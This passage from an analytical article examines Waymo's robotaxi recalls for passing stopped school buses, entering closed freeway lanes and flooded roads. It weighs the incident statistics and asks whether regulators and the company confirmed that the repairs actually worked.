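Even a failure that injures people may barely change the average injury rate. Suppose a defect puts a Waymo in a dangerous situation once every 2 million miles, and one in 100 of those situations ends in an injury. Over 271.3 million miles, the fleet would have about 136 dangerous incidents but only one or two injury crashes, raising its injury-crash total from 183 to about 184. The defect would still deserve urgent attention if the injured person was likely to be a child or a road worker.

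The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, although its crash rate per million miles is falling.

Outsiders cannot calculate the share of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars pass illegally, because neither Waymo nor NHTSA has published how many the cars encounter. NHTSA asked Waymo for each car's count in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). If Waymo's cars in Austin encountered 20 stopped buses per school day, 19 violations in 13 school weeks would be a failure rate of about 1.5 percent. At 200 per day, the rate would be about 0.15 percent.

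Waymo evidently has some of this information, because its filing mentions an analysis of "increased rates" of passing school buses. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board also reviewed how often human drivers pass them, but the filing gives neither rate. Five human drivers passed the bus on January 12, which suggests that the human rate is not negligible. The rate can't be calculated from that incident because nobody has reported how many other drivers stopped.

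It is also hard to judge whether a repair worked without knowing how many lane closures the cars passed. The June freeway recall followed 13 incidents in April and May, and the November recall followed 11 in October and early November. The June update might have cut the failure rate by more than half if Waymo's cars passed twice as many closures in the fall, but it might not have cut the rate at all if they passed fewer. Waymo expanded its California service in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*, but the expansion doesn't show how many closures its cars passed.

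### Is the recall system working?

Waymo presents its recalls as part of normal safety work. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a spokesperson called the two November recalls "standard steps" in refining the technology as it expands to more complex roads. When Waymo announced the school bus recall, its chief safety officer told The Robot Report that the company had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. He added that high standards also meant recognizing when its cars should behave better.

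Good evidence supports this view. Waymo restricted driving on the day of the San Antonio flood and held a safety meeting the day after five cars entered the Phoenix construction zones. It files detailed public accounts and can update every car within weeks. Its cars also kept monitoring for pedestrians as they passed the school buses, so a Waymo that passes a bus illegally may be less dangerous than a distracted driver who does the same. However, the Santa Monica crash shows how little time there can be to react when a child runs out from behind a vehicle.

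Austin's school officials saw the same process as a test on their students. In their letter, they accused Waymo of "endangering our students while it attempts to implement a fix" and asked it to stop driving for about eight hours on school days. Outside critics also exposed much of the problem, through news footage in Atlanta and bus cameras in Austin. The voluntary recall came after official pressure. In a November 24 email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked whether Waymo would file a recall, and the company decided to do so eight days later.

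The record of the repairs is the best way to choose between these views:

| Failure | Repair or restriction | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| School buses | Update complete November 17, 2025 | More violations, at least until March 2026 |
| Freeway ramp closures | New operating measures after April 19, 2026 | Seven cars in closed lanes on May 18 |
| Flooded roads | Restrictions from April 20, 2026 | Cars in flooded streets in May |
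| Closed freeway lanes | Update complete June 29, 2026 | 11 incidents from October 1 to November 9 |
| Officers directing traffic | Update complete November 6, 2026 | Too early to tell |

The table omits problems that dropped out of the news because the repairs worked, so it cannot be used to estimate how often Waymo's repairs succeed. It does show that the company kept cars in situations they had mishandled, or returned them there, without yet having good evidence that the repair worked. The recall system was fairly good at getting defects reported but much worse at confirming that they were fixed, so the repairs were partly tested on the public.

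A stricter approach would require that evidence before driverless service resumes. By the rule of three, showing that a car mishandles fewer than one in 1,000 closed lanes takes about 3,000 varied encounters without a failure. Waymo could collect these encounters in tests with specialists behind the wheel and supplement them with simulation. California now requires proof of an effective repair before it lets the company's driverless cars back on its freeways. Austin asked for a similar pause around school hours in 2025, but Waymo kept driving.
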